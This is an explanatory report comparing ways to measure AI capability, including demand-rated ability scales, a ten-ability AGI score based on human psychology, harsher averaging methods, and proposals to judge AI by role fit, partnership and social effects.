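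Cancer diagnosis avoids both problems. A tester can wait five years to see which patients develop the disease, then rate doctors and machines on the same scale, and either can score higher.

### Rating what a question demands

Hernández-Orallo also helped develop a more practical method, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Nature published the study in 2026. The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating test questions. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person takes to answer it. Both of these last two factors can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

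Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to "5+". In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

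The researchers then define a model's ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. To measure Llama 3.1's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was rated higher than the demand for natural science knowledge. They plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted an S-shaped curve, which crossed 50% at level 4.3, so Llama's ability score is 4.3. METR estimates its time horizons in much the same way, using hours of human work instead of levels.

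An ability of this kind depends much less on the mix of questions than an ordinary score does. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 question, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability would stay the same.

This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Some tests also require abilities other than the ones they are named for. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

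### Predicting success

Zhou and colleagues illustrate a prediction with four abilities. The names in the table are added here to make the example concrete.

| Ability | Model's level | Question's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of social science | 4 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 |

The model should fail, because the question needs level 4 in logical reasoning and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would lead to the opposite prediction, since the model's average level is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25. The model would need to reach level 4 in logical reasoning to have roughly an even chance of answering correctly.

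A small program learns from each model's past results how the ratings relate to success. It uses the ratings for the 18 demands and a nineteenth for how hard the answer is to guess, then estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly. AUROC, a standard measure of prediction, is the probability that the program gave a higher chance to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

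The researchers compared the program with two others that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. These are averages for 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
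| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The advantage of the ratings grows as the questions become less familiar, as we would hope if the ratings capture something general. Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. That figure probably comes from GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

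The predictions were less reliable for some of the best models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell to 0.83 for GPT-4o and to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because they had too few very hard questions, and they propose extending the scales from level 5 to level 10 and beyond. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but each higher level needs new questions. The 2025 version also covers only text, and only about 300 of its questions mainly test the understanding of other minds.

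### Ten abilities from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would count as AGI.

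| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
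| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a pictured maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The profile is more informative than the total score. GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and no marks for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a person.

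The framework has no fixed set of questions, so graders can choose the best tests available at the time. This makes contamination less of a problem, but two graders could give the same model different scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original figures in late 2026, though they don't describe the leading models of that time.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a very long record of its work each time. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. A low score is fair when the model fails such tasks. But people also rely on diaries and files, and an employer wouldn't care whether a system remembered a client's wishes or looked them up in its notes. For general capability,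 it seems more useful to test whether a system can do several weeks of connected work than to test where it keeps the information.

### Weights, averages and gaps

Because the ten abilities are weighted equally, some tasks within them get strange weights. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is part of a task worth one point, as much as planning. But changing the weights of the ten abilities doesn't affect the total much. Leaving out speed would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 60%, and leaving out memory storage instead would raise it to 63%.

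Averaging is a more serious problem, because it lets strengths make up for the complete absence of an ability. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore combines the scores with a family of averages that become progressively harsher on low ones:

*M_p* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s_n*^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here the *s* values are the *n* ability scores, and a smaller *p* gives low scores more weight. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the scores. A system that scores 90% and 10% on two abilities has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%, while a system that scores 50% on both gets 50% on all three.

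Fourati's final measure is the average of *M_p* for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

These lower figures also depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. With the scores in the table, replacing GPT-5's zero for memory with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives about 39%, even though no test could detect the difference between those two memory scores.

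Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is close to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things on unrelated scales. Hendrycks and colleagues have a better remedy, which is to publish the whole profile alongside the total. They say a model that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be seriously impaired.

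*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that one standard list of broad human abilities has 16 entries, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body, so they had already departed from the human template. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that working memory and processing speed, two of the ten abilities, aren't very informative about machines.

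The list may also omit something important. *a bad definition of agi* describes asking a model to make a change and then asking whether the change was a good idea. The model answered that it absolutely was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you the cut you asked for and then tells you it looks awful. A model could do well on every listed ability and still fail to use its knowledge at the right moment, so a profile needs to be checked against longer, less structured work.

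### Fitting, empowering and beneficial

The organisers of a conference held at King's College, Cambridge, for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper wanted to know what should replace his test. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl report in *From Imitation to Insight* that speakers repeatedly argued for a "portfolio" of tests. The psychologist Tom Griffiths explained that models do better when the kind of task is common and when the right answer is common. Testers could measure this with pairs of tasks that differ only in how common they are.

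Hernández-Orallo, Griffiths and five colleagues made a broader proposal in *The next Turing tests*, a Science article of August 2026. According to a summary by Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI, they recommend judging AI from the standpoints of diversity, partnership and systemicity instead of asking whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. The examples that follow are this report's own.

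Diversity concerns whether a system has the right profile for a particular role. A hospital that wants help translating discharge letters needs a system with strong language skills, medical knowledge and the ability to detect when its output may be wrong, but it doesn't need one that can solve mazes. The demand scales already allow part of this comparison. The hospital could rate a sample of letters on the scales, compare their demands with several models' abilities, and check the resulting predictions against real translations.

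Partnership concerns what happens to people who work with the system. Suppose trainee doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly with assistant A and 75% with assistant B. Six months later, working alone, A's trainees get 55% right, B's get 68%, and trainees who never had an assistant get 60%. Trainees did better while using A, but only B left them more skilled than those who had no assistant. A hospital could run this experiment now by randomly assigning trainees to A, B or no assistant, then testing them again without help.

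Systemicity concerns the effects on society as a whole. A system that writes job applications may help its first users. If everyone uses it, employers may receive ten times as many polished letters and learn less from each, leaving applicants no better off. Measuring these effects requires following both users and non-users, for instance by introducing the system in some regions before others. Villegas Moreno and colleagues list outcomes such a study could track, including well-being, autonomy, fairness, safety incidents and energy use.

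Systemicity is the hardest of the three to measure, since a system's social effects may take years to appear and depend on how people use it. The same model could be harmful in hiring and helpful in medicine, so it can't have one score for social benefit. Partnership and systemicity also measure something different from what Turing's test was meant to measure, since a chess tutor could suit its role, help its pupils improve and harm nobody while having almost no general capability.

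### The case for a human yardstick

According to the article, a single ladder leading up to human level and beyond gives a misleading picture of progress. The Turing test supports this view because it cannot measure ability above the human level, and the AGI score has a milder form of the same limit. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol could not score higher in that subject even though it solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

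There is still a strong case for comparing machines with people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Without that example, developers could choose a list of abilities that suits their models. Testing GPT-5 on a list based on human abilities made it obvious that the model could not store new memories. A list based on what language models do well might have left that ability out.

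Human comparisons are also easier to understand and use. A manager knows roughly what it means for a system to do a job as well as a trained accountant, but a score of 4.3 on a natural science scale means little without examples. Most workplaces, laws and tools are designed around human abilities, so a gap in a machine's abilities that seems unimportant in the abstract can stop it from doing the work. The field's founders made the same comparison when, as Gonçalves notes, they defined their problem as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human.

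The argument for ability profiles is strongest when human performance is a point on the scale and not the top. Testers could give accountants, doctors and schoolchildren the same rated questions as the models and plot the abilities of both groups together. Readers would then see where a machine is ahead of people or behind them, and its score could keep rising after it passed the best person. People would still help choose which abilities matter, but the list could include useful ones that no human has.

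This still leaves the problem of writing and checking questions that people can't answer. Hernández-Orallo points out that the difficulty varies by subject. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze, but judging a translated poem takes much of the skill needed to translate it. Scales for mathematics can therefore extend well beyond the human level, while scales for literary translation will depend for longer on what human readers can recognise.
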